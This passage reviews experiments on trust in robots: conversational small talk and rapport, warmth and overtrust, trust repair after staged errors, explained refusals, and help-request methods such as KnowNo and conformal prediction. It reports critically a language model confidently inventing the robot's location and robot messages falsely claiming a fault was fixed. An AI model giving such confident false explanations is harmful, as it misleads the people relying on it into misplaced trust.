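*See You Later, Alligator* (Pineda, Brown and Huang, 2025) varied the robot's conversation but kept its physical work the same. The experiment was also larger, with 58 people in the analysis. Participants built a structure out of plastic pipes and asked a robot arm for the yellow and green pieces. For all participants, a keyword search picked out these requests, and the arm confirmed them with ready-made phrases and fetched the pipes with preprogrammed movements. For half of them, GPT-4o added small talk loosely matched to interests such as travel, music or sport.

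People who worked with the chatty arm reported much more rapport with it (p < 0.001), and all 29 of them responded to its small talk. They took longer to finish than the other group because they spent more time idle, not more time working. Despite the greater rapport, they were not significantly less bored or more willing to work with the robot over a longer period.

The same arm fetched the same pipes for both groups, so its physical competence cannot explain the extra rapport. This is better evidence for an effect of conversation than the RoboGPT experiment provides. But rapport is different from trust, and Pineda and colleagues did not test whether people who liked the robot checked its work less or forgave its mistakes more readily. They leave tolerance of errors to future research.

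Small talk also introduced falsehoods that the plain robot could not have produced. When one participant asked whether this was the robot they saw when they walked past a nearby building, the language model answered that it probably was, although it had no information about the robot's location. Other participants felt obliged to keep talking, and one said, "I feel bad stopping it". That remark concerned a conversation after the work was over, but such reluctance would matter more if it made a worker slower to stop a moving arm.

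Pineda and colleagues excluded five of their 70 recruits because the speech recogniser had difficulty with their accents. Heron and Lau noticed before some sessions that participants struggled with spoken English. The most favourable findings about conversational robots thus come mainly from people whose speech the robots could understand. In a workplace with many accents and native languages, a robot might gain the trust of some workers and frustrate others, even if it grips and moves equally well for all of them.

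### Warmth in a robot that makes mistakes

To test whether warmth produces overtrust, researchers have to vary a robot's warmth and reliability separately. Two recent experiments did this, but neither used a language model.

In *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (Manor, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), 80 students worked with a robotic dog to search an outdoor area for cubes bearing the key to a code. A hidden operator controlled the dog, which never spoke. The dog found useful cubes for half of the students, while for the rest it mostly failed or led them to useless ones. The researchers also varied how attentive the dog was. An attentive dog followed the person around, danced when they found a useful cube and lowered its head when they did not. An inattentive dog kept its distance and did not react.

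The dog then advised each student on nine visual logic puzzles and recommended a wrong answer to five of them. Among students whose dog had searched badly, those with an attentive dog followed its wrong recommendations more often than those with an inattentive one, and about as often as students whose dog had searched well. Questionnaire scores for trust in the dog's abilities showed the same pattern. One student said he trusted the dog "not because it's always right" but because it made him feel he could count on it.

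This is stronger evidence of overtrust than any of the experiments with language models provides, because Manor and colleagues measured what people did as well as how they felt. People relied more on attentive dogs, even though every dog gave the same bad advice. However, the key difference in behaviour was only borderline significant (p = 0.05), and the researchers had told everyone that the dog was still in training, which gave people a reason to forgive its failures. Competence at one task also misled students, who followed a robot's wrong answers to logic puzzles because it was good at searching, though they had no evidence that it could solve the puzzles.

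Kumar, Itzhak and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Politeness cannot make up for robots' errors*. They had 59 engineering students test either a robot arm that brought coloured cubes or a mobile robot that visited rooms to find letters. Each student tried a polite and a strict version of the robot, both with and without errors. All dialogue was prewritten text on a screen. With both robots, students rated the strict version that worked correctly higher than the polite version that made mistakes.

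However, the polite arm's error was worse because it ignored an explicit choice. It let people choose a colour and then brought a different one, while the strict arm offered no choice and brought the cubes in an inconvenient order. The experiment may therefore underestimate how far politeness can soften people's reactions. Kumar's students could also compare all four versions and judge the faulty ones against the correct ones, while Manor's students judged only one dog. Most workers would also have only one robot, but over months they would see far more of its mistakes than either group of students did.

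Perceived warmth and competence also affect each other when people talk with a language model that has no robot body. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) reports an experiment that varied both qualities. Moving from the least to the most competent version raised competence ratings by about 3.0 points and warmth ratings by about 0.9. Moving from the least warm to the warmest version raised competence ratings by only 0.4. People evidently told the two qualities apart fairly well, but those who describe a robot they trust as friendly may do so partly because it works well.

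### Good dialogue as competence

It can be reasonable to trust a robot more because it converses well. If a robot takes spoken requests, understanding them is part of its job, so how well it understands them is evidence of how well it does that part.

In the earlier example of the tool-fetching robots, a warmer voice and better dialogue might raise Ben's trust in his robot by the same amount, but only better dialogue would justify the increase. His robot brought the right tool only 60 times in 100, so he needed to check each one. A warmer voice would not make it right more often, so Ben should keep checking however much he likes it. Suppose instead that most of its errors come from vague requests, and that it learns to ask, "The long bit or the short one?" If it then brings the right tool 95 times in 100, as Ana's robot did, he can reasonably stop checking.

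*Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Zhang, Knibbe and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for treating dialogue as competence. In the study, 32 people stocked a mock grocery shelf and prepared a mock medical injection with Tiago, a mobile robot with an arm. GPT-4o generated the robot's replies and chose its actions. For half of the participants, the researchers instructed the model to misinterpret requests in plausible ways, for example by taking "Can you...?" as a question about the robot's abilities. They also varied whether the robot confirmed its interpretation aloud before acting.

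Only correct interpretation had a statistically reliable effect on how well people felt that they and the robot understood each other. Confirming aloud did not, although with eight people in each of the four groups, the study could have missed a modest benefit. Zhang and colleagues also report that communication took people more effort with confirmation. The published standard error for that result is implausibly small for 32 participants, which suggests a problem with the statistical model. In interviews, people objected less to this effort in the medical task, where a mistake would matter more.

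Zhang and colleagues did not measure trust, so their experiment cannot show how much of the extra trust in other studies was deserved. It suggests, however, that people judge a working conversation largely by whether the robot gets the request right. This would help explain why RoboGPT gained so much over fixed commands, but the language model on the forklift gained so little over a script people already understood.

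However, a robot that understands every request may still drop the drill, and Manor's students show how readily people extend trust from one ability to another. Once the robot had understood them a few times, some of Zhang's participants also began to speak to it as they would to a person and gave fewer details, leaving it to fill in the rest. A trust questionnaire would miss this form of reliance. It saves effort as long as the robot guesses correctly, but gives the robot less information when a request is unusual.

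## Experiments on how robot errors reduce trust and what restores it

A robot that has won people's trust with good conversation will still sometimes drop a drill or bring the wrong one. To study the effects of such errors, researchers usually measure trust, make the robot fail at a chosen moment, have it attempt a trust repair such as an apology, and measure trust again. Because the failure is staged, every participant sees the same one and the researchers know its true cause.

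A simple way to express the result is the share of the lost trust that came back:

share recovered = (trust after repair − trust after error) / (trust before error − trust after error)

If people's trust falls from 80 to 50 after a robot's error and climbs to 65 after the robot attempts a repair, they have regained half of the trust they lost. They might have regained it without the repair, because people may calm down or see the robot succeed. A good experiment therefore includes a group whose robot fails and offers no repair. Ideally, it also includes a group whose robot never fails, to confirm that the staged error lowered trust.

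Trust usually falls after a robot makes an error, even when the error does little harm. In *Error recovery in wearable robotic Co-Grasping*, people wore a robot that helped them grip objects. They recovered from most of its errors and did not take significantly longer to finish the task, but they still trusted it less. In *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction*, however, trust fell after a series of error-free trials and rose after trials with staged errors, for no obvious reason. The errors in these two experiments involved grip and gaze cues, not language.

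### Errors in conversation

*Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior* (Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues, *Science Robotics*, 2026) reports an experiment in which a robot made conversational errors. According to Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, 50 men talked with Pepper, a humanoid robot that a hidden operator controlled from a script, without a language model. Half of the men met an animated Pepper that gestured, nodded and made eye contact. The others met a motionless Pepper with the same script.

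Each man had three sessions with the robot, Pepper. He chatted with it, picked a survival item for a desert island and ranked paintings, and could change his mind after hearing the robot's arguments. The first two sessions went smoothly, but in the third Pepper made irrelevant remarks, gave illogical reasons, interrupted and asked the man to repeat himself. A language-driven robot with poor speech recognition could easily make the same errors.

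Reported trust fell sharply for both versions. The robot's influence, measured by how often people changed a decision to match its advice, fell by more than half. This drop in reliance was appropriate because the robot's arguments no longer made sense.

Topoglu and colleagues also conclude, on weaker evidence, that expressiveness can make errors disproportionately damaging to trust. *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary*, by four of the researchers (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026), reports that errors reduced trust in the robot and its influence whether or not it was expressive. But people's brains responded differently when the expressive robot erred, with activity rising in regions that people use to reason about other minds. Men with more oxytocin, a hormone usually associated with bonding, also trusted that robot less and took its advice less often. The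 full chain from brain activity through oxytocin to trust and influence comes from exploratory analyses, which look for patterns instead of testing a prediction. The errors also came only in the last of three sessions, when the men may have been tired. Topoglu and colleagues report that checks that varied the order gave only slight support for the pattern.

The finding seems to conflict with the experiment by Manor and colleagues, in which people kept following an attentive robotic dog that had searched badly, but the dog remained attentive while it failed, whereas Pepper's interruptions were themselves rude. Warmth may make people more forgiving of a failed search but not of rudeness.

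### Whether the robot notices

A robot has to recognise that something went wrong before it can repair trust. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) varied how much a robot appeared to know about its own failures. They used TIAGo, a mobile robot with one arm, without a language model, and programmed its failures and recorded its speech in advance. The robot took turns with each of 54 people placing pieces in six tangram puzzles, in which flat shapes fill a silhouette.

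The robot failed in the second, fourth and sixth puzzles. It either froze for 15 seconds while holding a piece, put a triangle in the wrong place, or failed to grip a piece and carried on as if it were holding one. Eighteen people saw the same failure three times, and 36 saw each failure once. Everyone experienced three reactions, in varying order:

| Apparent awareness | What the robot did after the failure |
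|---|---|
| None | Carried on without comment |
| Partial | Said that something might have gone wrong, apologised and asked the person to fix it if necessary |
| Full | Named the fault, apologised and, if a piece was misplaced or missing, corrected this itself |

Average trust fell from 6.66 to 5.69 out of 7 after the first failure. When the robot had misplaced or failed to grip a piece, people trusted it more if it showed partial or full awareness than if it stayed silent (p < 0.001 in each comparison). Partial and full awareness did not differ significantly. When the robot stayed silent, some people were unsure what to do, and one recalled being "very lost and unsure whether to help or not". After a freeze, none of the reactions made a significant difference, probably because the robot resumed by itself and the person had nothing to fix.

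In the partial reaction, the robot asks for help. Some people liked getting a clear instruction, while others felt that the robot was passing its work to them. The partial reaction preserved trust about as well as the full one, which is useful because detecting that something is wrong is easier than diagnosing it. But both reactions included an apology, and the full one usually included a correction, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of noticing the error, apologising for it and fixing it.

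The paper's abstract also states that repeating one kind of failure reduced trust less than a mixture of failures did. The statistical tests do not support this (p = 0.36). Only ratings of the robot's intelligence differed significantly, and only after the second failure. The idea is still plausible, since people may think a recurring fault is confined to one part of the robot but take varied faults as a sign that the whole machine is unreliable. With only six people for each type of repeated failure, the experiment was probably too small to test this reliably.

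### What an apology restores

In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025), 30 students worked with a four-legged robot that carried an arm, a small screen and a speaker. The robot did two tasks, in either order: fetching foam bricks for a wall and counting the bricks left in storage. Participants gave commands by pressing a button, and the robot used scripted expressions, not a language model. After a success it showed a happy face with a short confirmation. After a failure it showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance.

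Participants rated their trust on the 14-item Trust Perception Scale. Before working with the robot, they averaged 65.3 out of 100.

| Average trust after | Fetching bricks | Counting bricks |
|---|---|---|
| success and happy face | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| sad face and apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |
| a pause for reflection | 65.2 | 61.0 |

By the formula above, trust recovered by 44% in the fetching task (8.6 of the 19.5 points lost) and by 38% in the counting task. Little of this recovery faded during the short pause.

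In the fetching task, average ratings of the robot's warmth and communication fell to the mid-60s after the failure and rose to the high 70s after the apology, higher than before participants had worked with it. Ratings of its competence and consistency fell to the low 50s and recovered only to the low 60s. This makes sense, because an apology shows that the robot can communicate politely but gives no evidence that it will bring the right brick next time. At least five of the 14 items in the trust score concern qualities such as friendliness, support and communication, so an apology can raise the overall score even if people are hardly more confident that the robot will succeed.

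Among the five participants with the most negative attitudes to robots, trust fell further after the apology in the fetching task. Several of them said that on a noisy, hurried building site they would prefer immediate action to an apology. Five people are too few to generalise from, but an earlier experiment with 100 people, summarised by the online research archive CPS-VO, also found that people's attitudes affected how well attempts to repair trust worked.

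Naderi and colleagues had no comparison group whose robot failed without apologising, so some of the recovery in trust might have happened without an apology. An experiment on refusals suggests this possibility.

### Explaining a refusal

People can lose trust in a robot that has made no mistake if it declines an instruction for a good reason they cannot see. In *When Robots Say No*, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied this with 38 people who played a firefighting computer game. The player's robot teammate did not use a language model. It followed a preprogrammed route and displayed prewritten messages. Halfway through the game, the player called the robot to a fire that needed both of them, but it did not come for 30 seconds because it was helping somebody leave the building.

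Half of the players saw only the message "I'm busy." The others read that the robot could not come yet because it first had to help someone evacuate. Players rated their trust from 1 to 10 at nine points, including just before the refusal, just after it and at the end.

| Average trust | "I'm busy" | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Before the refusal | 8.11 | 7.95 |
| Just after | 4.26 | 4.74 |
| At the end | 6.21 | 7.89 |
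| Share of loss recovered | 51% | 98% |

Players who received an explanation at first lost almost as much trust as those who didn't, but they then regained nearly all of it. Players who received no explanation still regained half of the trust they had lost, presumably because the robot came back and helped with further fires. The difference between the groups at the end was statistically significant (p = 0.026). Measuring trust only right after the refusal would have missed most of the benefit of explaining.

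A longer questionnaire, the Trust Perception Scale, gave a less favourable result. Players filled it in before and after the game, and the average fell by 6.4 points without an explanation and 5.8 points with one. Webb and colleagues point out that only the first drop was statistically significant, but the two are almost the same size. Some of the difference in the ratings during the game may also reflect tone, because "I'm busy" is curt as well as uninformative.

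The explanation was true within the game, but the players could not see the evacuation, so they would presumably have reacted the same way to an invented excuse. The result shows that a plausible reason can restore trust, but not that people can recognise a faithful explanation.

### Comparing the repairs

According to *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, an apology can include an expression of regret, an explanation, an admission of responsibility, an offer of repair, a promise and a request for forgiveness. A denial instead rejects responsibility. Researchers combine the parts of an apology differently, so an "apology" in one experiment may include something that another experiment tests as a separate strategy.

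*The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair* (Esterwood and Robert, 2023) tested apologies, promises and denials separately. In the online experiment, 400 people checked boxes that a virtual warehouse robot had picked. The robot used prewritten sentences and no language model. In four of the five groups, it picked the wrong box three times out of ten. It then apologised in one group, promised to do better in another, denied the mistake in a third and stayed silent in the fourth. In the fifth group, it made no errors.

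Apologies and denials worked better on people who had said beforehand that the robot could have feelings and other conscious experiences, but promises worked no better on them. This may be because an apology seems sincere only to people who think the robot can feel regret. Esterwood and Robert measured these beliefs but did not change them, so people who credit robots with feelings may simply be more forgiving. They caution that designing a robot to seem capable of feeling could be deceptive.

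Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, compared messages by their effect on reliance. In a simulated hospital, participants made 60 deliveries of medicine, and each time they either sent a robot or steered one by hand. The robots succeeded 75% of the time when sent alone and gave a prewritten message after each failure. No language model was involved. From the choices of 16 people, the researchers estimated how each event moved a person between two hidden states, high trust and low trust:

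| What happened | Chance that high trust stayed high | Chance that low trust became high |
|---|---|---|
| Successful delivery | 100% | 21% |
| Failure, then denial | 88% | 0% |
| Failure, then short explanation | 83% | 0% |
| Failure, then long explanation | 74% | 10% |
| Failure, then apology with promise | 67% | 4% |

Denial was the best message for preserving high trust, and a long explanation was the best for rebuilding low trust. A successful delivery was twice as likely as the long explanation to rebuild low trust. These are rough estimates from few people, and without a silent robot for comparison, they do not show whether any message was better than none. Mangalindan and colleagues advise against denial when the robot is at fault. This advice does not apply to a truthful denial, such as saying that nobody was there to receive the medicine, which tells the person where the problem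 lies.

Promises have the most mixed results. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite one experiment in which a promise to improve raised trust more than an explanation of the failure did. In another, trust fell further when a robot broke its promise than when it had offered no response to its first failure. The two results are compatible, since the value of a promise depends on whether the robot keeps it. If errors are independent, a robot that succeeds 75% of the time has about a 6% chance of completing its next ten tasks without an error (0.75¹⁰). At 95% reliability, the chance is about 60%. A language model trained on human apologies may well add "it won't happen again", so designers have good reason to forbid the phrase.

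A robot that corrects its own error shows the person something it can do. Tabatabaei and colleagues describe an experiment in which robots that corrected their mistakes without asking restored trust better than robots that waited for permission or did nothing. In their own study, though, asking the person to fix the problem restored trust about as well as the robot correcting it. An unannounced correction is also another unexpected movement near a worker's hands, so the method that best restores trust is not always the safest.

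### After several errors

Verbal attempts to repair trust seem to work less well when a robot keeps making errors. In another experiment by Esterwood and Robert, 240 people worked with a robot that made three mistakes and responded with apologies, denials, explanations or promises. None of these fully restored its trustworthiness after the third mistake, according to the University of Michigan's *Robot* (2023), which does not mention a language model. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), which proposes using a language model to guide repairs, reviews earlier research and also reports that apologies, explanations and promises become less effective as violations accumulate.

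In the experiment with 400 people, however, apologies and denials continued to help after repeated errors among people who strongly believed that the robot could have conscious experiences. Such repairs can soften the third loss of trust and still leave trust well below its original level, so this result may be compatible with earlier findings, although Esterwood and Robert see a contradiction.

People also become less willing to use a robot again after repeated failures. The share of Naderi's participants who would have given the robot another similar task fell from 90% after one failure to 63% after a second. Some of those who refused said that two errors in two simple tasks suggested the robot was too unreliable for construction work.

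Naderi and colleagues therefore propose an error threshold. After two failures in a row, the robot would stop relying on apologies and change how it works. It could show evidence for its results, ask a person to confirm before it continues, or switch to a safer fallback procedure. They did not test this proposal, but a calculation suggests that the threshold could separate good robots from bad ones. If a robot fails at a proportion *e* of its tasks and its errors are independent, the average number of tasks until it has failed twice in a row is

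(1 + *e*) / *e*²

A robot that fails 5% of the time would reach the threshold for human supervision after about 420 tasks on average, and one that fails 40% of the time would reach it after about 9. The rule would therefore rarely bother people who work with a reliable robot.

The rule can count only failures that someone or something detects. In the tangram experiment, the robot that carried on with an empty gripper would not have counted that error. Waiting for two failures is also too risky if the first could injure someone, so dangerous actions would need confirmation from the start. Still, unlike a better-worded apology, the proposal reduces reliance on the robot when its record gives people reason to doubt it.

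### When the fault remains

Restoring trust is desirable only if the robot deserves it. Webb's robot deserved it because it had refused for a good reason and was working properly. Esterwood and Robert warn that if a robot still has the same fault, successfully repairing trust could lead people to trust a machine they should not, with physical and psychological risks. In the University of Michigan article, they advise that a robot should master a task before it tries to regain people's trust in its ability to do that task.

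The hospital experiment shows how a successful repair can hurt the person it persuades. Participants earned 50 points when a robot delivered the medicine alone, lost 100 when it failed and earned 30 when they steered it themselves. A robot sent alone therefore earned an average of

0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100 = 12.5 points

This is 17.5 points less than a manual delivery. Counting only points, and not the effort of steering, sending a robot was worthwhile only if it succeeded more than about 87% of the time. People in the high-trust state sent the robot on 91% to 100% of deliveries, and people in the low-trust state on about half. A message that moved someone from low to high trust therefore lowered their score by about 8 points per delivery on average. Some of the long explanations also included a claim that staff had fixed the problem or were fixing it, although the robots' success rate never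 improved.

A robot can instead help people calibrate their trust by telling them what it still gets wrong. If a tool-fetching robot says, "I misread worn labels, so please check those," the worker can check the tools with worn labels and rely on the robot for the rest. This message would probably produce a lower trust score than a charming apology, but it would also lead to fewer mix-ups between tools.

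Scripted robots can explain their failures accurately because the researchers staged those failures. A language model can give an equally confident explanation without any access to the cause. A designer could let the model name a cause only when the robot's sensors or fault records support it. Otherwise, the robot could say that something may have gone wrong and ask the person to check, as TIAGo did in its partial reaction.

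## Tests of robots that ask for help when uncertain

A robot can avoid some errors by asking for help before it acts, but it has to recognise when its choice is doubtful. Pathak and Krishna found that a language model's stated confidence is a poor guide to this. Since 2023, researchers have tried to correct for this by checking a model's probabilities against requests with known answers. Most of their tests use real language models or vision-language-action models, but few include a person who answers the robot's questions.

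### How KnowNo decides to ask

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced this approach with KnowNo, a method for robots that plan with a language model. The model receives a text description of the objects in view, the person's request and a few examples. It writes four possible next steps, and KnowNo adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then chooses an option by its letter, and KnowNo records the probability the model gives each letter. Letters are easier to compare than whole sentences, because long sentences tend to have low probabilities simply for being long. In one simulated setting, scoring sentences instead raised the share of requests on which the robot needed help from 79% to 100%.

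These probabilities may be badly wrong, so KnowNo adjusts for them with conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's scores into a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. The researchers first collect *N* example requests, called the calibration set, and label the right option for each. Every example gets a score:

score = 1 − probability that the model gave to the right option

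They then choose an acceptable error rate ε, sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position (*N* + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. This score, *q*, fixes the threshold for new requests. The prediction set contains every option that reaches it:

prediction set = all options with probability ≥ 1 − *q*

If the set holds exactly one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the person.

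Suppose somebody tells a kitchen robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one. The numbers in this example are invented. With 19 calibration examples and an acceptable error rate of 20%, the 16th lowest score determines the threshold, because (19 + 1) × (1 − 0.2) = 16. If that score is 0.70, the threshold is 1 − 0.70 = 0.30.

| Option | Probability for "Put the bowl in the microwave" | Probability for "Put the plastic bowl in the microwave" |
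|---|---|---|
| Plastic bowl in microwave | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Metal bowl in microwave | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| Plastic bowl in drawer | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Metal bowl in drawer | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| An option not listed here | 0.05 | 0.01 |

With the vague request, both bowls pass the threshold, so the robot asks which one the person means. With the clear request, only the plastic bowl passes, so the robot acts. If the owner accepts an error rate of only 5%, the threshold is set by the score at position 19, which is the highest. If that score is 0.95, the threshold falls to 0.05 and the robot asks about the clear request too.

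### What the guarantee promises

Conformal prediction guarantees that

Pr(the right option is in the prediction set) ≥ 1 − ε

If the new request comes from the same source as the 19 examples, its score is equally likely to fall at any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. The score therefore has at least a 16 in 20 chance of being no higher than *q*, in which case the right option is in the set.

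The guarantee holds on average over many requests and over the calibration sets that the researchers might have drawn. KnowNo uses a slightly stricter threshold so that, with 99% probability, the calibration set in use will meet the target. Even then, the guarantee does not apply to each individual request. A robot could meet an 80% target while mishandling every request that involves metal, as long as such requests were rare. The guarantee also counts all errors equally, whether the robot opens the wrong drawer or microwaves a metal bowl. The expected-cost rule would make the robot more cautious about the bowl.

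KnowNo can still plan correctly when the language model's probabilities are inaccurate, but it asks the person for help more often. Ren and colleagues mostly used PaLM 2, a Google model, but also tried GPT-3.5, which favoured the options labelled D and E regardless of their content. With GPT-3.5, KnowNo planned correctly 87% of the time but asked for help on 86% of requests, compared with 67% with PaLM 2.

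For tasks with several steps, KnowNo scores each calibration example by the lowest probability the model gave the right option at any step, so the guarantee covers the whole sequence. Ren and colleagues tested this multi-step version on an arm that sorted toy food according to a simulated person's tastes, and the single-step version on a mobile robot in an office kitchen.

| | Sorting arm | Kitchen robot |
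|---|---|---|
| Target success rate | 75% | 85% |
| Correct plans | 76% | 87% |
| Completed tasks | 74% | 76% |
| Help requests | 58% of steps, 92% of trials | 67% of tasks |
| Completed tasks without any help | 38% | 51% |

A simpler method, which adds options until their combined probability reaches a chosen total, needed help on 81% of the kitchen tasks to plan equally well. KnowNo needed less help, but its robots still asked often. In the kitchen, help raised the share of correct plans from 62% to 87%, with about 2.7 requests for every planning mistake avoided. The tests deliberately included many ambiguous instructions, and the models date from 2023, so these rates are a poor guide to how a current robot would perform in ordinary use.

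The kitchen robot met its target for correct plans but not for completed tasks. The guarantee depends on the robot being able to carry out whatever it chooses, but the robot failed to carry out about one correct plan in eight.

### When the guarantee weakens

The ranking argument fails if new requests differ from the calibration examples. Suppose a robot's prediction sets contain the right option for 90% of clear requests and 40% of vague ones. If 80% of requests are clear, the sets contain the right option 80% of the time overall. In a workshop where half the requests are vague, the same robot's rate drops to 65%.

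Fresh calibration examples would restore the guarantee but might not make the robot's questions useful. In *AmbiK*, Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025) first tested KnowNo on the short tasks from its original paper and got similar results. They then tested it on written kitchen tasks with more objects and several steps, after recalibrating it on 100 of them. Each ambiguous task had an almost identical clear version. KnowNo and two related methods usually gave both versions prediction sets of similar size, and in most settings the simulated robot either always asked for help or never did. Telling the model to label its answer "certain" or "uncertain" often worked better. The newest models tested were GPT-4 and Llama 3, so current ones may distinguish the two versions more reliably.

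*AmbiK* also distinguishes ambiguities that a robot should ask about, such as which mug somebody prefers, from those it should not need to ask about, such as whether to wash the vegetables for a salad. The size of a prediction set cannot show this difference, because it reflects only how many options the model rates as plausible.

The right action may also be missing from the model's list. If the prediction set includes "an option not listed here", the person can supply the action, though they may name one that the robot cannot perform. Otherwise, the robot may carry out a wrong action without asking, or offer a choice between wrong actions, in which case the person has to stop it.

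Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, deal with this last case. Their robot arm uses a diffusion policy, a model that generates movements from camera images. The system samples ten possible movements, predicts their outcomes and has Google's Gemini describe them. Gemini then picks from the descriptions and "none of the above", and conformal prediction turns its probabilities into a set of options. If the set contains several options, the robot asks what the person wants. If it contains only "none of the above", the robot asks the person to steer the arm. In a cup-placing task, people intervened in 6% of steps on average, compared with 10% when a person watched the arm and decided when to step in.

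The person's answer can also be wrong. Ren and colleagues assume that people always answer correctly. If people chose the wrong option in 10% of the kitchen robot's requests, the share of correct plans could fall from 87% to about 80%, which is below the target. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain*, point out that hard questions can lead to wrong or hesitant replies, and then to more questions. Their system therefore accounts for both how easily a person could answer and how much the answer would narrow the choice. It identified the right object in 88.5% of 120 test scenes.

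Some evidence suggests that prediction sets help people choose. In a randomised trial that did not involve robots, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, found that people were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed-size sets with the same coverage guarantee.

### Help requests from models that output movements

KnowNo needs a short list of options in words, which a vision-language-action model does not produce. Such a model's errors often build up gradually as the gripper drifts away from an object, and there may be no single moment at which the model chooses between two plausible plans.

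Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025), in *INSIGHT*, looked for signs of uncertainty in the movements themselves. They used π0-FAST, a vision-language-action model that generates each short burst of movement as a string of tokens, as a chatbot generates text. For every token, INSIGHT calculates four numbers from the model's output. One is entropy, which is near zero when the model puts almost all its probability on a single token and high when it spreads the probability over many. Another measures how improbable the chosen token was. The other two are meant to separate uncertainty in the situation from gaps in the model's knowledge. A small neural network processes these numbers in order and estimates whether the robot needs help at that step.

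Karli and colleagues compared two ways of labelling the examples from which the network learns. Under strong supervision, an expert marks each step at which the robot's movement does not advance the task. Under weak supervision, the label records only whether the whole attempt succeeded. Training then treats each failed attempt as containing at least one step that needed help, and the network has to learn to identify such steps. Weak labels take much less effort to produce and are more objective, but they are less informative.

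The researchers tested both versions on a real robot arm in a toy kitchen, with 160 attempts in familiar scenes and 469 with moved or unfamiliar objects. For comparison, they used conformal prediction to set a threshold on average-style scores for each step, aiming to miss no more than 20% of the steps that needed help. The table uses the expert's step-by-step labels as the standard. Its figures for conformal prediction are for thresholds set with strong labels and entropy.

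| | Needed requests made, familiar scenes | Requests that were needed, familiar scenes | Needed requests made, changed scenes | Requests that were needed, changed scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSIGHT, strong supervision | 78% | 80% | 43% | 73% |
| INSIGHT, weak supervision | 19% | 85% | 10% | 71% |
| Conformal prediction | 82% | 32% | 75% | 45% |

In familiar scenes, conformal prediction met its guarantee, missing fewer than 20% of the steps that needed help, but two-thirds of its requests were unnecessary. A single score for each step discards the order in which uncertainty rises and falls, information that INSIGHT's network can use.

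In changed scenes, the calibration examples no longer represent the new attempts, so the conformal guarantee does not apply. Karli and colleagues therefore treat the conformal results there only as a diagnostic baseline. Conformal prediction missed 25% of the steps that needed help, more than its limit. INSIGHT also got much worse, missing 57% even with strong supervision. Conformal prediction's F1 score, which combines the two percentages in the table, was slightly higher, at 0.56 against 0.53 for INSIGHT. INSIGHT's advantage is therefore clear only where the robot's surroundings resemble its training data.

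In a separate analysis of timing, the strongly supervised version made about seven requests per failed attempt and 0.7 per successful one. The weakly supervised version made about 1.6 per failed attempt and 0.1 per successful one, and its first request in a failed attempt usually came later. Nobody answered these requests. If a person had corrected the arm after the first request, several of the others might not have occurred, so seven probably overestimates how many a person would have to handle.

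### Setting the threshold by whole tasks

Token probabilities have two further drawbacks. According to *CalVLA* (2026), a model trained to imitate demonstrations does not explicitly learn whether its behaviour will succeed, so its confidence can stay high after a missed grasp. Many newer vision-language-action models also generate continuous movements without tokens. *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the chance of success from the model's internal activity. In simulation, help in 10% of attempts raised success from 88.7% to 94.7%. However, the researchers chose which attempts would get help after seeing each one in full, which a working robot could not do.

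*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026) presents R2-VLA, the most complete later method. R2-VLA learns to predict how far the robot's next movement will differ from an expert's, and asks for help when the predicted difference exceeds a threshold. Liu and colleagues choose the threshold by its effect on whole tasks, since a small deviation may ruin the task at some moments but not at others.

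For each candidate threshold, they run *N* tasks from start to finish, with expert help whenever the robot asks, and count the failures, *F*. They then calculate how likely such a good result would be if the true failure rate were exactly the highest acceptable rate, ε:

*p* = Pr(*B* ≤ *F*), where *B* follows a binomial distribution with *N* trials and failure probability ε

A threshold passes if *p* is small enough, and the test gets stricter as the number of candidates increases. Among the thresholds that pass, the researchers choose the one with the fewest help requests. For example, with 20 runs and a limit of 20% failures, having no failures gives *p* = 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. A single failure raises *p* to about 7%, which would not meet the usual 5% standard even for one candidate.

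Liu and colleagues tested R2-VLA in simulation with three vision-language-action models and four groups of tasks. It reached its target success rate in 11 of the 12 combinations. With π0-FAST, the model that INSIGHT used, average success rose from 62.8% to 72.0%. Asking equally often but at random moments gave 65.5%, so R2-VLA timed its requests well. Asking when the model's own entropy exceeded a threshold gave 70.2% and took more requests than R2-VLA.

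These gains required expert help at 49% of decision points. The expert was another trained model, which can supply movements instantly and without fatigue. A person in that role would be steering the arm about half the time. The success targets were also modest, at 40% for the longest tasks, and π0-FAST needed help at 66% of decision points to meet that target. A robot can meet a statistically sound guarantee of this kind and still be one that few workplaces would want. Calibration would also be a burden outside simulation, because each candidate threshold needs its own set of complete runs with an expert on call.

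### Patience and trust

These experiments mostly measure how often the robot succeeds and how often it asks, but neither figure shows how much a request burdens the person. Yuan and colleagues count a spoken question as one step of steering the arm, because answering is easier. That is reasonable if the person is standing idle beside the robot, but not if they are holding a heavy part in both hands.

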